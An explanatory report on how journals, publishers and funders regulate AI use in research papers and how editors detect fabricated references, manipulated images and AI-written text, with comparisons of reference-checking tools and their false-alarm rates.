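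Elsevier lets authors use AI to organise literature and suggest sources, but they must check every source and declare any tool that selected, collated, generated or edited references. Springer Nature lets authors use AI to check citation formats, generate references and sort bibliographies, as long as they make sure that every citation is relevant, accurate and truthful.

A ban on formatting references with a chatbot helps prevent errors, because a chatbot asked only to rearrange a list can also alter it. But nonexistent references can get into a paper in other ways. The psychologist who lost track of her drafts, for instance, blamed AI-assisted redrafting. The JAMA Network allows redrafting with disclosure, so an author could follow the instruction about references and still end up with false ones. Reference managers no longer guarantee an accurate list either. Elsevier points out that Mendeley,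 EndNote and others now offer generative AI options, and asks authors to declare any they use.

None of this changes authors' responsibility for their work. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026) quotes the journals' principle that authors must answer for all the content they submit, whether AI or people produced it. Elsevier holds each co-author accountable for ensuring that questions about the accuracy of any part of the work are investigated and resolved. A co-author who never read the reference list would therefore struggle to argue that someone else was responsible for it.

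Most of these rules focus on whether a cited work exists, and few deal directly with miscitation. But Elsevier asks authors who use AI to confirm that their sources are correctly represented, and Joubert and Riedlinger ask reviewers at the *Journal of Science Communication* to judge whether cited sources support the argument. Authors can't easily use a chatbot for this check because, as the two editors note, chatbots can't access paywalled databases and many publishers prohibit users from uploading articles to them.

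### Images and data

Publishers are much stricter about images, because a picture can be the evidence itself. *Updated generative AI policies for journals* (Zhang, 2026) explains Elsevier's approach by contrasting conceptual diagrams with images that represent research evidence. Authors may use AI to help draw a flow chart or timeline if they say so in the caption. They may use it for a graph only if a reproducible method, described in the paper, produces the graph directly from the data. They may not use it to create or alter primary images such as microscopy, X-rays or western blots (a laboratory test for proteins). Even brightness and contrast adjustments require established image software.

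The JAMA Network bars AI-made or AI-altered clinical images unless they are part of a disclosed research method. It accepts uniform adjustments to brightness and contrast if the authors name the software and keep the unedited originals. Elsevier's editors may ask for the original, unprocessed images behind a data visualisation and for documentation of how the authors used AI. Such a request can expose an invented figure, because an author who has no underlying data will struggle to produce any. A forgotten chatbot declaration is easier to fix, since the author can add a sentence.

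### Chinese journals in October 2026

Several Chinese academic publications issued statements within three days of each other in October 2026, after public controversy over papers with many forged references. The news report *人工智能虚构史料、伪造文献频现，多家期刊声明抵制* (Yue, 2026), whose title refers to AI-invented historical sources, describes three of them.

*Shilin*, a history journal, prohibits authors from using AI to forge or alter documents and data or to invent the provenance of a historical source. The ban expressly covers adding AI-generated references to a paper without verifying them. The journal reasons that history depends on citing and testing sources, so it also bars authors from using AI to generate, restore, colour or otherwise change historical photographs, maps, or images of books and archives. Authors may use AI to make charts from reliable data if they label the charts and keep them distinct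 from the evidence.

A preprint platform for Chinese music journals bars authors from using AI to produce a paper's core theory, original views or main conclusions, a broader restriction than the large Western publishers impose. The platform also prohibits invented references and archive sources, and reserves the right to treat violations as breaches of academic ethics.

*Science Technology and Engineering* gives the most detailed account of what counts as a false reference. Its editors classify forging references as serious misconduct. Besides nonexistent works, their definition includes real references deliberately attached to claims they don't support, long lists of works the authors never read, and second-hand citations presented as if the author had read the original. Depending on the paper's stage, the editors will reject the submission, cancel its acceptance, or retract the published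 paper and delete it from the online platform. They may also refuse the authors' later submissions and notify their employers and funders.

Some of these offences are common in papers written without chatbots. A journal that enforced the whole definition would catch a lot of ordinary bad scholarship, and its editors would need a way to find out what an author had read.

### What funders require

NIH refuses applications that AI has substantially developed, in whole or in part, because a funder pays for a plan and the people who will carry it out, whereas a journal judges a finished paper. NIH does allow AI to help with limited aspects of an application. According to the University of Maine, NIH issued the rule in a notice on 17 July 2025, and it took effect on 25 September.

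NIH's published reminders don't define "substantially". They advise researchers to use AI to edit or polish text where institutions, journals and funders allow it, so light editing appears to be safe. An applicant who asks a chatbot to draft the whole background section and then revises it has no clear way to know whether the section still qualifies.

NIH also advises researchers to describe any AI use clearly in applications, manuscripts and presentations. Journals usually accept AI drafting if it is declared, but declaring it in a grant application might give NIH a reason to refuse the application. Applicants whose AI use is close to NIH's limit therefore have a motive to disclose less, and NIH can't easily identify them.

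Another NIH rule can be enforced without proof that AI wrote anything. The agency accepts no more than six applications a year that name the same principal investigator, the researcher who leads the project. It introduced the limit partly because AI tools were increasing the number of applications. Officials need only count applications to enforce it. However, the limit also applies to a researcher who writes seven applications without help, and an applicant can still submit six with nonexistent references.

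The National Science Foundation's definition of misconduct includes acts committed through AI-based tools, but it doesn't cover whether applicants may draft with a chatbot. A researcher funded by both agencies would need to consult other sources to find out what each allows.

### What reviewers may do

NIH prohibits its reviewers from using generative AI to write their critiques. Publishers are more permissive about using AI to write reviews but strict about confidentiality, because an unpublished manuscript belongs to its authors. ICMJE asks reviewers and editors not to upload a manuscript to any AI system where confidentiality can't be assured, unless the authors explicitly agree. The JAMA Network prohibits reviewers from putting a manuscript into any external AI tool.

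Elsevier lets reviewers use a private AI tool that doesn't keep or train on what users enter to improve the language of a report or help with a background literature search, but they may not enter any information from the manuscript, even there. Springer Nature's policy is somewhat looser and accepts that reviewers may sometimes use a limited amount of manuscript content in a secure or institutionally approved system.

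These restrictions protect authors, but they also make fabrication harder to catch. A reviewer for an Elsevier journal who doubts the reference list can't paste it into a chatbot with web search to find out which works exist, and has to look up the titles one by one. Springer Nature also warns that some AI-text detectors, which estimate whether a language model wrote a passage, keep uploaded text and train on it, so they are unsuitable for unpublished papers. Checking therefore falls mainly on the publishers' own staff and systems.

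### Records in universities and laboratories

ORI does not require American universities to have a policy on generative AI, so some mainly pass on other organizations' rules. The University of Maine's notice, for example, quotes NIH's warnings and refers researchers to the university's administration and compliance offices.

In *Disclosure & Transparency*, the Usher Institute, a health research institute at the University of Edinburgh, advises researchers to name the AI tool and its purpose, provide a basic audit trail such as example prompts or a summary of use, and confirm that a person checked the output. It also advises them to look up funder and publisher policies early, because expectations vary.

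Publishers are now asking for similar records, so even a laboratory without a policy has reason to keep them. Elsevier tells authors to record which tool and model they used and how. It suggests saving prompts, outputs and the tool's logs, along with tracked changes or annotated drafts that show how people reviewed the text. Authors should be able to produce these records if an editor asks. JMIR Publications, which publishes digital health journals, also reserves the right to ask for prompts and responses. Authors submitting to a JAMA Network journal need the software's name, version and manufacturer, and the dates they used it.

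A laboratory that wants to be able to submit to any of these journals would have to save its prompts and outputs as it works, record the model and date each time, and store the original images, because nobody can reconstruct all of this from memory a year later. Few of the rules require this much, but any of the journals might ask for part of it.

Elsevier also requires authors to check the terms of any AI tool they use. The terms must keep their unpublished manuscript confidential, give the company no right to train on it, and place no limits on the tool's output that could prevent publication. Many researchers will be surprised that this is their responsibility, and an individual author has little power to negotiate with an AI company.

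### The rules side by side

The table gives each body's answers to the same four questions. For the two Chinese journals, "none reported" means Yue's article mentions no such rule.

| Body | May AI write text? | Where must authors disclose it? | Who answers for references? | Consequence named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | Yes, if authors review and edit it | Cover letter and paper | Authors | Corrective action for nondisclosure, possibly a misconduct finding |
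| COPE | Yes | Methods or similar section | Authors | No specific penalty |
| Springer Nature | Yes, but not in place of the author's judgement | Declaration at the end; Methods for research use | Authors | No specific penalty; existing integrity procedures apply |
| Elsevier | Yes, with a genuine contribution from the author | Separate section before the references | Authors, who must check every source | Possible rejection for fabricated references |
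| JAMA Network | Yes, except opinion pieces, letters and comments | Acknowledgment section | Authors, who may not use AI to generate or format them | None reported by RheumNow |
| Taylor & Francis | Yes | Methods or Acknowledgments | Authors | Return for correction, or rejection if there are many bad references |
| *Shilin* | None reported | Captions of AI-made charts | Authors, who must verify AI-generated ones | None reported |
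| *Science Technology and Engineering* | None reported | None reported | All authors | Rejection, retraction, limits on submission, notice to employers and funders |
| NIH | Only limited help | In the application (advice) | Applicants | Refusal to consider the application; possible referral to ORI |

Taylor & Francis described its penalty to Retraction Watch. Its own statements focus on acknowledging AI use and on the principle that only people can be accountable for a paper.

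Penalties are the weakest part of the rules. Everyone makes the author responsible for references, but few state the penalty for a false one, and Elsevier says only that it "may" lead to rejection. Vague rules give editors the room they need to treat two bad references in forty, which may come from carelessness, differently from eighteen in thirty, which suggest something worse. But they also mean that authors can't predict what will happen to them, and that two editors at the same publisher can treat the same mistake differently.

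### How a breach could be shown

The easiest way to police nonexistent references is to hold authors responsible for them, because the paper alone is enough to show a breach. The editor doesn't need to prove that the author used AI.

The rule is crude, though, because it requires authors to check everything but rarely specifies what checking involves. Reading the abstract of each cited work would catch nearly all nonexistent references, but catching miscitations can require reading the full papers.

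The wording of the offence also matters. *Shilin* prohibits the use of unverified AI-generated references, so an author who trusted a chatbot without checking its references has broken the rule. *Science Technology and Engineering* penalises forging and inventing references. An author who pasted in a chatbot's answer might reply that they had invented nothing, and the editors would then have to show intent or treat carelessness as forgery. *Shilin*'s rule is much easier to apply to the typical case of one or two bad references in a long list, though its editors would still have to show that the references came from AI.

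Prohibitions on AI use are harder to enforce. If the biologist has a chatbot format forty genuine references without errors, the list looks the same as one from a reference manager. The JAMA Network could learn of the breach only from the author, a co-author or an accidental trace in the file. NIH faces the same problem in deciding whether AI substantially developed an application. Leftover chatbot remarks would be strong evidence, but only the least careful applicants leave them in, and AI-text detectors give only a probability.

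A prohibition can still do some good before submission. "Do not use AI for references" is simple enough for a tired author to follow, and following it avoids one common source of error. An author who breaks such a plain rule may also find it harder to claim that the rules were unclear.

Disclosure rules are less strict than bans because they let authors use AI if they say so. They are just as hard to enforce, since an editor has to prove that an author used AI and didn't say so. Dishonest authors have no reason to disclose AI use, and RheumNow notes that some authors avoid disclosure because they fear that editors will be biased against them or because they don't know how to do it.

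A declaration of AI use can become evidence against the authors who make it. Elsevier's suggested wording has authors state that they reviewed and edited the AI-assisted content and take full responsibility for it. If the paper turns out to contain nonexistent references generated by AI, that statement was at least partly untrue. An author who used the same chatbot without declaring it has made no such statement. The rule is meant to encourage openness, but it makes careless authors easier to catch out if they disclose their AI use than if they don't.

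Disclosures can also be too thin to be useful. The RheumNow article on the JAMA rules ends with a note that its author used AI to research and organise the content and remains responsible for its accuracy. The note gives no tool, version or date, and would not meet the standard the article describes, and readers can't tell from it which sentences to check.

Records of prompts and drafts are a partial solution because they can show how a reference got into a paper. In the biologist's case, a saved chat might show that the original list was sound and that two references appeared when the chatbot reformatted it. That would suggest carelessness rather than deliberate invention. But the author keeps the records and chooses what to hand over. A missing log might mean the biologist is hiding something, or only that they used a free account and closed the window.

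## Checking references before publication

Editors need only the paper to enforce a rule against nonexistent references, but someone has to look up every cited work. Reference lists have grown too long for reviewers to do this by hand, according to The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences*. Editors increasingly use reference-checking software instead. It is cheap, and the better tools catch most nonexistent references, but they also flag many real ones, so a person has to check the results.

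### How a check works

Russinovich and colleagues released RefChecker, the tool they used for their conference audits, as open-source software. Most other checkers follow similar steps. Suppose an editor runs RefChecker on the biologist's manuscript.

RefChecker first has to find the reference list and split it into forty entries. This is hard because a PDF records where each character sits on the page but not which characters make up a title. *RefChecker*, the software's documentation by Russinovich, recommends using a language model for this step, with GROBID, a program for reading academic PDFs, as the fallback. RefChecker then separates each entry into title, authors, year, venue and any identifier, such as a DOI. The documentation warns that GPT-4o may invent DOIs at this point, so the check itself can introduce fabrications.

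RefChecker then searches for each work in Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex, Crossref, the computer science index DBLP and the ACL Anthology, which holds papers on language technology. It needs several databases because none is complete. Stringhini and Blackburn built a similar tool, Hallucinator, and used it when they were programme chairs of two computer science conferences (*Is This the Real Life?*, 2026). In one batch of papers, the tool looked up 2,641 references in DBLP and matched 1,941, so it had to search elsewhere for the rest.

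A database search usually returns something, so the software has to check whether the result is the cited work. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) sets out a full procedure for this. The program looks up the cited DOI and scores how similar the title registered for it is to the cited title, based on the number of single-character edits between them. A similarity of 85% or more counts as a match, and 50% to 85% as a partial match. If neither the DOI nor an arXiv number confirms the work, the program searches Crossref and OpenAlex for the title. If a search fails, for example because a server doesn't respond, and no other search finds a match, the program records "not checked" instead of "not found".

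RefChecker applies fixed rules to decide which references need a closer look. It picks out a reference if:

- no database holds the work
- the DOI or arXiv number leads to a different paper
- the link is broken or leads to a different paper
- the reference has three or more authors and fewer than 60% of them match any known paper.

RefChecker reports small discrepancies, such as a year that is off by one or a different name for the same conference, separately from suspected fabrications. There can be many of them. The documentation's sample report on a well-known 2017 machine-learning paper lists 55 errors, including a citation of "Minh-Thang Luong" where the database has "Thang Luong".

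A language model then searches the web for the exact title, authors and venue of each suspicious reference, and rates fabrication as likely, uncertain or unlikely. One scan of a whole conference cost about 4 US cents per paper, according to Russinovich and colleagues.

The last step is for a person to look up the remaining references. *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), a feature in *Nature*, gives a sensible order for doing this: follow the link or DOI, search the web, then search the archives of the journal named in the reference. *Nature*'s reporters did this for the 100 most suspicious publications out of more than 4,000 that a commercial checker had scanned. They confirmed at least one invalid reference in 65. In 22 the suspect references were genuine, and in 13 the reporters couldn't tell.

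### Why most flags can be wrong

A journal that checks 250 manuscripts with forty references each would check 10,000 references. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.27% of references in PubMed Central were nonexistent in August 2025, which would be 27 of the 10,000. A checker that catches 90% of these would flag about 24. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 9,973 real references, it would add about 100 false flags, and only about one in five of the 124 flags would be correct.

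A checker that wrongly flags 1% of real references would raise more false flags than correct ones in published papers, where real references outnumber nonexistent ones by about 370 to one. If submissions were much worse, with 2% of references nonexistent, the rate that *HALLMARK* treats as realistic for a conference, the same checker would raise 180 correct flags and 98 false ones per 10,000 references.

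The 90% and 1% are assumptions, and published tests have found worse performance. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, ran five free tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found problems in 33. RefChecker flagged 32 of these, but also 36 of the 71 sound references. The table applies these results, and those of two other tests, to the journal with 27 nonexistent references in 10,000.

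| Tool and test | Bad references caught | Real references wrongly flagged | Flags per 10,000 references | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed checker | 90% | 1% | 124 | 24 |
| RefChecker, Badalova and Mayr | 97% | 51% | 5,080 | 26 |
| CheckIfExist, Badalova and Mayr | 94% | 48% | 4,800 | 25 |
| Hallucinator, Badalova and Mayr | 88% | 39% | 3,960 | 24 |
| HalluCiteChecker, Badalova and Mayr | 55% | 28% | 2,820 | 15 |
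| HalRef, Badalova and Mayr | 73% | 75% | 7,460 | 20 |
| Hallucinator, Stringhini and Blackburn | 96% | 2.6% | 280 | 26 |
| Two-stage check, *HALLMARK* | 99% | 3.7% | 400 | 27 |

A journal would probably get better results than Badalova and Mayr's rates suggest. Their test has only 71 sound references, more than half of them from one document, so a single awkward layout could distort the results. They also counted wrong venues and outdated publication details as problems, although RefChecker's rules for fabrication deliberately exclude these.

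Hallucinator did far better when its developers tested it on 50 papers from NeurIPS 2025 in which GPTZero had already found nonexistent references. It extracted 2,649 references and flagged 172, and the developers confirmed 107 of those. The developers have an interest in the result, and the tool works best on computer science papers, but the false-alarm rate from this test is still more informative than Badalova and Mayr's because it is based on about 2,500 real references.

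*HALLMARK* tested checkers on 2,526 references, most of them real papers or deliberately altered versions of real papers. The checkers wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 70.2% of the real references. The program with the lowest rate only tests whether a DOI works, and it caught 22% of the bad references. The two-stage check in the table passes a reference to a language model only when a rule-based program gives an uncertain result. *HALLMARK* calls this check's score an upper bound because the team developed the program alongside the test.

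A test that contains only known fakes can't show how many real references a checker would flag. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its evaluation of a checker on 100 confirmed fakes from NeurIPS. The checker's results also varied from run to run, because it uses a language model to extract the references.

The largest real deployment came close to the assumed checker. Naddaf and Quill report that GPTZero screened more than 700,000 references in submissions to ICLR 2026 and flagged 9,000 for manual checking. That is about 129 flags per 10,000 references, so GPTZero can't have wrongly flagged much more than 1.3% of the real ones.

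An audit of a whole literature needs a much lower error rate. In an interview titled *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* ("Is AI causing a crisis in biomedical research?"; Lin, 2026), Topaz called false alarms the hardest technical problem his team faced. One false alarm per 10,000 references would have produced about 9,700 across the 97.1 million in his audit, more than twice the number of fabrications he reported.

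### What to do with a flag

An editor should look up a flagged work before contacting the author. *HALLMARK* points out that a flag amounts to an accusation against a named person, and recommends using it only as a prompt for human review.

Editors need to look up flagged references, not just count them. If a checker wrongly flags 1% of sound references, about a third of manuscripts with forty sound references would get at least one flag, and 6% would get two or more. An editor who acted only on manuscripts with many flags would catch the worst cases but miss the typical one, which has one or two bad references.

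A second check helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. If another checker with the same error rates but independent errors looked at the 124 flagged references, it would flag about 22 of the 24 nonexistent works and only one of the 100 real ones. In practice, two checkers that search the same databases will fail on the same obscure journals, so an editor who opens the journal's own table of contents adds more than another program does.

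The author can often confirm fastest whether a cited paper exists, because someone who has read it can send a copy or a working link within minutes. An author who pasted a made-up reference from a chatbot won't be able to do this. Editors can keep the number of requests small by asking only about references they have failed to find.

An editor's workload depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate. Running RefChecker on the 250 manuscripts would cost about $10, at 4 cents each. If an editor spends five minutes on each flag, 124 flags take about ten hours and 5,080 take more than 400. A good interface can speed up the checking. Hallucinator attaches a ready-made Google Scholar search to every flag, and Stringhini and Blackburn say they sorted through their NeurIPS flags in minutes.

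### How real works get flagged

Stringhini and Blackburn found that technical reports are often missing from every database, as are works from some publishers in law and the social sciences. Ten of their false flags were real works that the tool couldn't find anywhere, such as old papers that Google Scholar lists only because others cite them. Translated titles also cause false flags, so a historian who cites many Polish journals will probably receive more of them than a computer scientist.

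Software can make these gaps worse if it treats one failed search as proof that a reference is bad. In *HALLMARK*, GPT-5.1 with access to several databases caught 97% of the bad references but also flagged 48% of the real ones, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match. *HALLMARK* recommends flagging a reference only if it is missing from all the databases or its details contradict a record. Without database access, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 76% of real references to papers from 2024 and 2025, compared with 41% for older papers. Newer models may do better, but an editor would need to test them on real submissions before relying on them.

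Of Stringhini and Blackburn's 65 false flags, 32 came from errors in extracting text from the PDF, such as words hyphenated across lines or journal names that ran into the title. Another 23 came from mismatched author lists. For example, a database may name individual authors for the GPT-4 report when the paper cites OpenAI, or list a book's editor instead of the chapter's author.

Extraction errors badly distorted the first version of İlter's own study, which reported in January 2026 that 17% of the references in 50 survey papers could not be traced. After a reader's question, İlter repeated the audit using the papers' source files instead of PDFs. The software had often run DOIs together with the text after them, and had treated fragments of tables as references. None of the 939 "phantom" references in the first version proved to be fabricated.

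The new audit found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. İlter found them by reviewing 326 doubtful references with the help of an AI assistant, so about one in 25 of those was fabricated. The software's labels were a poor guide to which references were fabricated, since only 5 of the 13 were among the 49 it had marked as not found or as having an identifier for a different work.

### How invented works get through

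The other eight fabricated references looked like partial matches because their titles resembled those of real papers. An editor who investigates only references with no match would miss them.

References that pair a real title with the wrong authors are just as difficult to check. When Stringhini and Blackburn asked Claude Opus 4.5 for a survey paper, it cited a real 2011 study of malicious web links but replaced the three authors with seven other people. A checker that compares only titles would accept the reference. *HALLMARK* found that swapped authors and titles that differ by a word or two were the hardest errors for almost every language model to detect. Comparing authors helps only if the search first finds the real paper, and İlter's comparison caught only two of nine references that mixed real and invented details.

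Checkers, like the audits, differ on whether a real work with false authors counts as a fabrication. When *HALLMARK* rescored its tools to count flagging a real work with wrong details as a mistake, their ranking changed. An editor comparing tools therefore needs to know what each one counts as a fabrication.

A valid identifier doesn't prove that a reference is sound. Two of İlter's fabricated references each combined a real paper's correct arXiv number with invented authors and an altered title. The journal's production software may also attach real papers' identifiers to invented references, as the commenter on Retraction Watch's story suspects. A later check of the identifier alone would then find a real paper and approve the reference. Editors can reduce this risk by checking the author's original list before production staff add identifiers, and by comparing each reference's title and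 authors with the record behind its identifier.

Google Scholar is now unreliable as a final check that a reference exists, because it lists some nonexistent works. Stringhini and Blackburn traced several. None seemed to have a PDF, and the papers that cited them were themselves AI-generated and had reached Google Scholar through arXiv. Most reference-checking software avoids Google Scholar because it blocks automated searches, and people use it to settle the doubtful cases. The false entries can therefore mislead people at the step meant to correct the software's errors. A copy of the paper or a page on the publisher's site is better evidence than an entry showing only a title and a citation count.

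### Why miscitation is harder to catch

A check for miscitation has to find the cited work's full text, identify the claim it is meant to support, and judge whether it does. For the adult drug trial cited as evidence of safety in infants, the software would need to identify from the text that the patients were adults.

spinellis.gr's *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references* suggests that submission systems could quickly check the metadata attached to each citation, but concedes that this can't show that the work supports the claim. It is sceptical of such tools generally, because it sees papers padded with citations as the deeper problem.

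*RefVerifier* (2026) describes a tool that tries to check both that a reference exists and that it supports the claim. After confirming that the reference exists, the tool looks for a PDF in the user's own files, then on arXiv and the ACL Anthology, then in five open-access services, and finally on Google Scholar. It stops at the first valid PDF, checks that the title on the first page matches the reference, and then compares the paper with the claim. If the paper is available only behind a paywall, a reviewer has to upload a copy, so coverage will be poorest in fields that publish little in open access.

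Cost is a smaller obstacle than access. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) estimates that its method, which first rewrites each claim in a standard form, costs 1.1 cents per citation, mostly for retrieving the cited work. A manuscript with forty citations would cost about 44 cents to check, roughly eleven times as much as RefChecker's scan. The study suggests that publishers with large workloads check only the most important citations, and that experts review any that the software labels as major errors. For the biologist, the most important citations would be the papers that the main argument depends on, not those in the introduction's first paragraph.

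Springer Nature has a simpler tool that flags submissions with several irrelevant references. *New research integrity AI tool added to Springer Nature's growing portfolio* (2025) says the publisher's research integrity staff then check the manuscript by hand. This can catch citations unrelated to the paper's subject, but not a relevant paper that says the opposite of what the author claims.

Miscitation is likely to become a larger share of the problem as checkers spread, because authors and AI agents writing papers can run the same software before submission. Stringhini and Blackburn accept that their tool makes this possible. They would still prefer that authors remove nonexistent references before submitting, since readers can at least compare a real reference with the claim.

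### Conferences that check

Computer science conferences have published the most detail about how they handle flagged references. At ICLR 2026, software searched several databases and the web for every reference. ICLR (2026) reports that the software had a significant false-positive rate, partly because of translated titles. Area chairs, who oversee groups of papers, reviewed the flagged references first, and the programme chairs then checked them again. At least three people examined each flagged paper before the chairs desk-rejected those with confirmed fabricated references, and authors could appeal.

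The chairs told *Nature* that about 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged references, but would not say how many of them they rejected. That number can't exceed 779, the conference's total desk rejections for all reasons.

ACL 2026 ran its software much later, on the final versions of papers it had already accepted. According to ACL (2026), experts confirmed nonexistent references in more than 100 of them, and the chairs rejected those papers even though some authors might already have booked travel. The ACL executive later decided that the papers must go through the normal resubmission process. Reviewers had caught other cases earlier, but the chairs used the automated system only once the papers were due for publication and anonymity no longer applied. Because confidentiality rules delayed the check, reviewers spent time on papers that a check at submission would have stopped.

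| Venue | Papers checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ACSAC 2025, computer security | 408 submissions | 8 rejected |
| ICWSM, January 2026, social media research | 298 submissions | 11 with false references |
| USENIX Security 2026, first cycle | 1,181 submissions | 21 rejected |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 submissions | About 1,000 flagged, rejections not published |
| ACL 2026 | Accepted papers | Over 100 rejected |
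| *Review of International Political Economy*, January 2026 | About 100 submissions | 25% rejected |

The first three figures come from Stringhini and Blackburn, who chaired ACSAC and ICWSM and looked up every flag by hand. Rates of 2% to 4% are low enough for a small team to handle.

The political economy journal's 25% is much higher, which fits the high rate among social science preprints, but it is one editor's result from a single month. Alison Johnston, the co-lead editor, told *Nature* that she uses the plagiarism software iThenticate to find unusual matches in the references and then checks them herself. She doesn't accept resubmissions of rejected papers.

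### Publishers that check

Publishers are adopting reference checkers quickly but say less about the results. Frontiers screens manuscripts when they arrive and flags about 5% for possible reference problems, such as citations to irrelevant, retracted or nonexistent works. Its head of research integrity told *Nature* that not all of these turn out to be real problems. The physics publisher IOP Publishing checks submissions to all its proprietary journals with Veracity, a commercial tool from Grounded AI.

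The *Lancet* journals also use software to screen references at submission. Sabine Kleinert, a senior editor there, told National Business Daily, a Chinese newspaper, that the software can't reliably identify highly realistic AI-generated references, so editors check further if they have doubts. The journals will reject a paper with inappropriate invented references even after accepting it. If the problem seems common at an institution, they may suggest that it give its researchers more training in using AI.

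Other publishers were still deciding what to do in spring 2026. Retraction Watch reported that Springer Nature was "actively exploring" the problem of nonexistent references but had launched only its tool for irrelevant ones. In May, PLOS was exploring options for screening references across all its journals, and Taylor & Francis said it was investing in technology and specialist staff, Retraction Watch reported.

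Publishers also respond differently to confirmed cases. Springer Nature told *Nature* that it withdraws submissions with such references. Sage, like Taylor & Francis, may reject the manuscript, or allow revisions if the findings still stand and there is no sign of broader wrongdoing. Wiley may ask the author to clarify minor issues. The biologist's two bad references could therefore get the submission withdrawn by one publisher but lead only to a request for clarification from another.

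More journals may soon have a reference checker built into their submission system. *Grounded AI Partners with Silverchair to Bring Veracity’s Citation Analysis* (Hansen, 2026) announced in September that Veracity will become part of the integrity checks in ScholarOne, which journals use to receive and manage manuscripts. Journals on the system may not all use it, and editors may not have time to follow up on the references it flags.

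Grounded AI's chief executive told *Nature* that Veracity flags about ten times as many potentially problematic references in submissions as in published work, which suggests that publishers already catch many of them. But he sells the software, and the submissions came from pilot programmes that may not resemble the published sample. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their journal versions and estimated that 85% of the nonexistent references remained in the published papers.

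Authors are still best placed to check a reference list, but asking the chatbot that wrote the list to check it is a poor method. Stringhini and Blackburn had two AI agents write survey papers and then correct their own references. Claude Opus 4.5 reduced its false references from three to one. OpenAI's Codex 5.3 began with six, fixed one and introduced another. Newer versions of both are now available. Human authors also miss false references. Topaz told Lin that he began his audit after an AI tool inserted a nonexistent reference into a commentary he was writing. He had checked the references himself, but the journal's editor found the error.

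## Detecting AI-written text, invented data and generated images

Editors can look up a cited work to check that it exists, but there is no similar catalogue of chatbot output or laboratory measurements. They therefore have to judge text, data and images by indirect signs or ask the authors for proof.

Researchers use AI-text detection to estimate how much of a large body of papers AI helped to write, and some editors use it to decide whether an author broke a rule. The second use requires much greater accuracy. The estimates are good enough to show trends, but a detector score is much weaker evidence against an individual author. Neither use shows whether anything in a paper is false.

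### Estimating the AI share of a body of papers

Chatbots overuse certain words. In peer reviews for the ICLR 2024 conference, the chance of finding "meticulous" in a sentence rose 34.7-fold and "commendable" 9.8-fold, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a thesis. Anyone who knows how often people use such a word, and how often AI text contains it, can work out the proportions of a mixture of the two:

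observed frequency = (1 − α) × human frequency + α × AI frequency

Here α is the share of the texts that AI wrote or edited. Solving for it gives

α = (observed − human) / (AI − human)

In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) found that the word "these" appeared in 50% of the PubMed Central abstracts they studied from December 2025. The trend from 2018 to 2022 suggests that without AI it would have appeared in 33%. If 75% of AI-edited abstracts contain the word, then α, the share of abstracts edited with AI, is (0.50 − 0.33) / (0.75 − 0.33), or about 40%. The 60% of abstracts without AI would then contribute about 20 percentage points and the other 40% would contribute 30, which adds up to the observed 50%.

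The 75% is only an illustration. Nobody can measure the AI frequency directly in published papers, because nobody knows which ones AI edited. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, get round this by producing AI-modified text themselves and comparing its vocabulary with that of papers from 2020. They then fit α to many words at once. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) sets out the steps:

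1. For each word on a list, count the share of human sentences and the share of AI sentences that contain it.
2. Take a sentence from the papers under study. Multiply together the human shares of the listed words it contains, and one minus the human share of each listed word it lacks. The result, P, is the probability of that pattern of words if a person wrote the sentence. The AI shares give Q in the same way.
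3. For any value of α, the probability of the sentence is (1 − α)P + αQ.
4. Choose the α that makes all the sentences together most probable.

If the list contains only one word, this procedure gives the same answer as the formula above. A longer list makes the result less sensitive to changes in how often any one word is used.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on papers from 2022 into which they had mixed known amounts of AI text, from none to 25%. The estimates were always within 3.5 percentage points of the true share. They estimated that by September 2024 the AI share of sentences in arXiv abstracts was 22.5% in computer science and 7.7% in mathematics. ChatGPT came out on the last day of November 2022, yet the estimates for that month were between 2.4% and 3.4% in the four groups for which they report a figure, so an estimate of 2% or 3% is not evidence that anyone used AI.

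Such estimates depend a good deal on which AI text is used for comparison. Holzwarth and colleagues note that two studies of this kind put the AI share of the same computer science abstracts at 18% and 35% because they used different models and prompts. Holzwarth and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming only that a word can't appear in more than 100% of AI-edited papers. For the word "these", this gives a minimum AI share of 0.17 / 0.67, or 25%. To bring the minimum close to the true share, they then count papers that contain at least one word from a large set, chosen so that nearly every AI-edited paper should contain one. In simulations, the result was within two percentage points of the true share.

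On this measure, 89% of the biomedical papers in their collection showed signs of AI-assisted writing or editing by December 2025. The figure depends on a forecast of how people would have written without AI. The estimate would be too high if scientists have picked up words that chatbots use often from reading their output. It would be too low if scientists have started to avoid those words.

Some kinds of paper also resemble AI text more than others. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) applied Liang's method to computer science papers posted on arXiv from 2020 to 2022. The method classed 13.1% of review papers as AI-generated, compared with 1.9% of other papers. Elazar and Antoniak used these false-positive rates to correct their later estimates. For example, a raw estimate of 30% for review papers would fall to about 19% if the method missed no AI text.

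Estimates also differ because they count different things. The 89% includes any paper in which AI polished a few paragraphs. *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature* used the commercial detector Pangram to look for whole passages written by AI, and found at least one in 12.4% of the papers that 13 major journals published in 2025. Neither figure measures how many papers contain fabricated material. If most papers in a field show signs of AI help, those signs give an editor very little evidence about whether a paper's results are real.

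### Why a score is weaker evidence against one author

About a third of human-written abstracts contain "these", so an editor can't tell from that word alone whether AI wrote a particular abstract. Estimates of AI use across a group of papers don't show whether any single manuscript used it, as He and Bu acknowledge about their own estimates. Detectors are more reliable than checking for a single word because they analyze the whole passage, but they still make mistakes.

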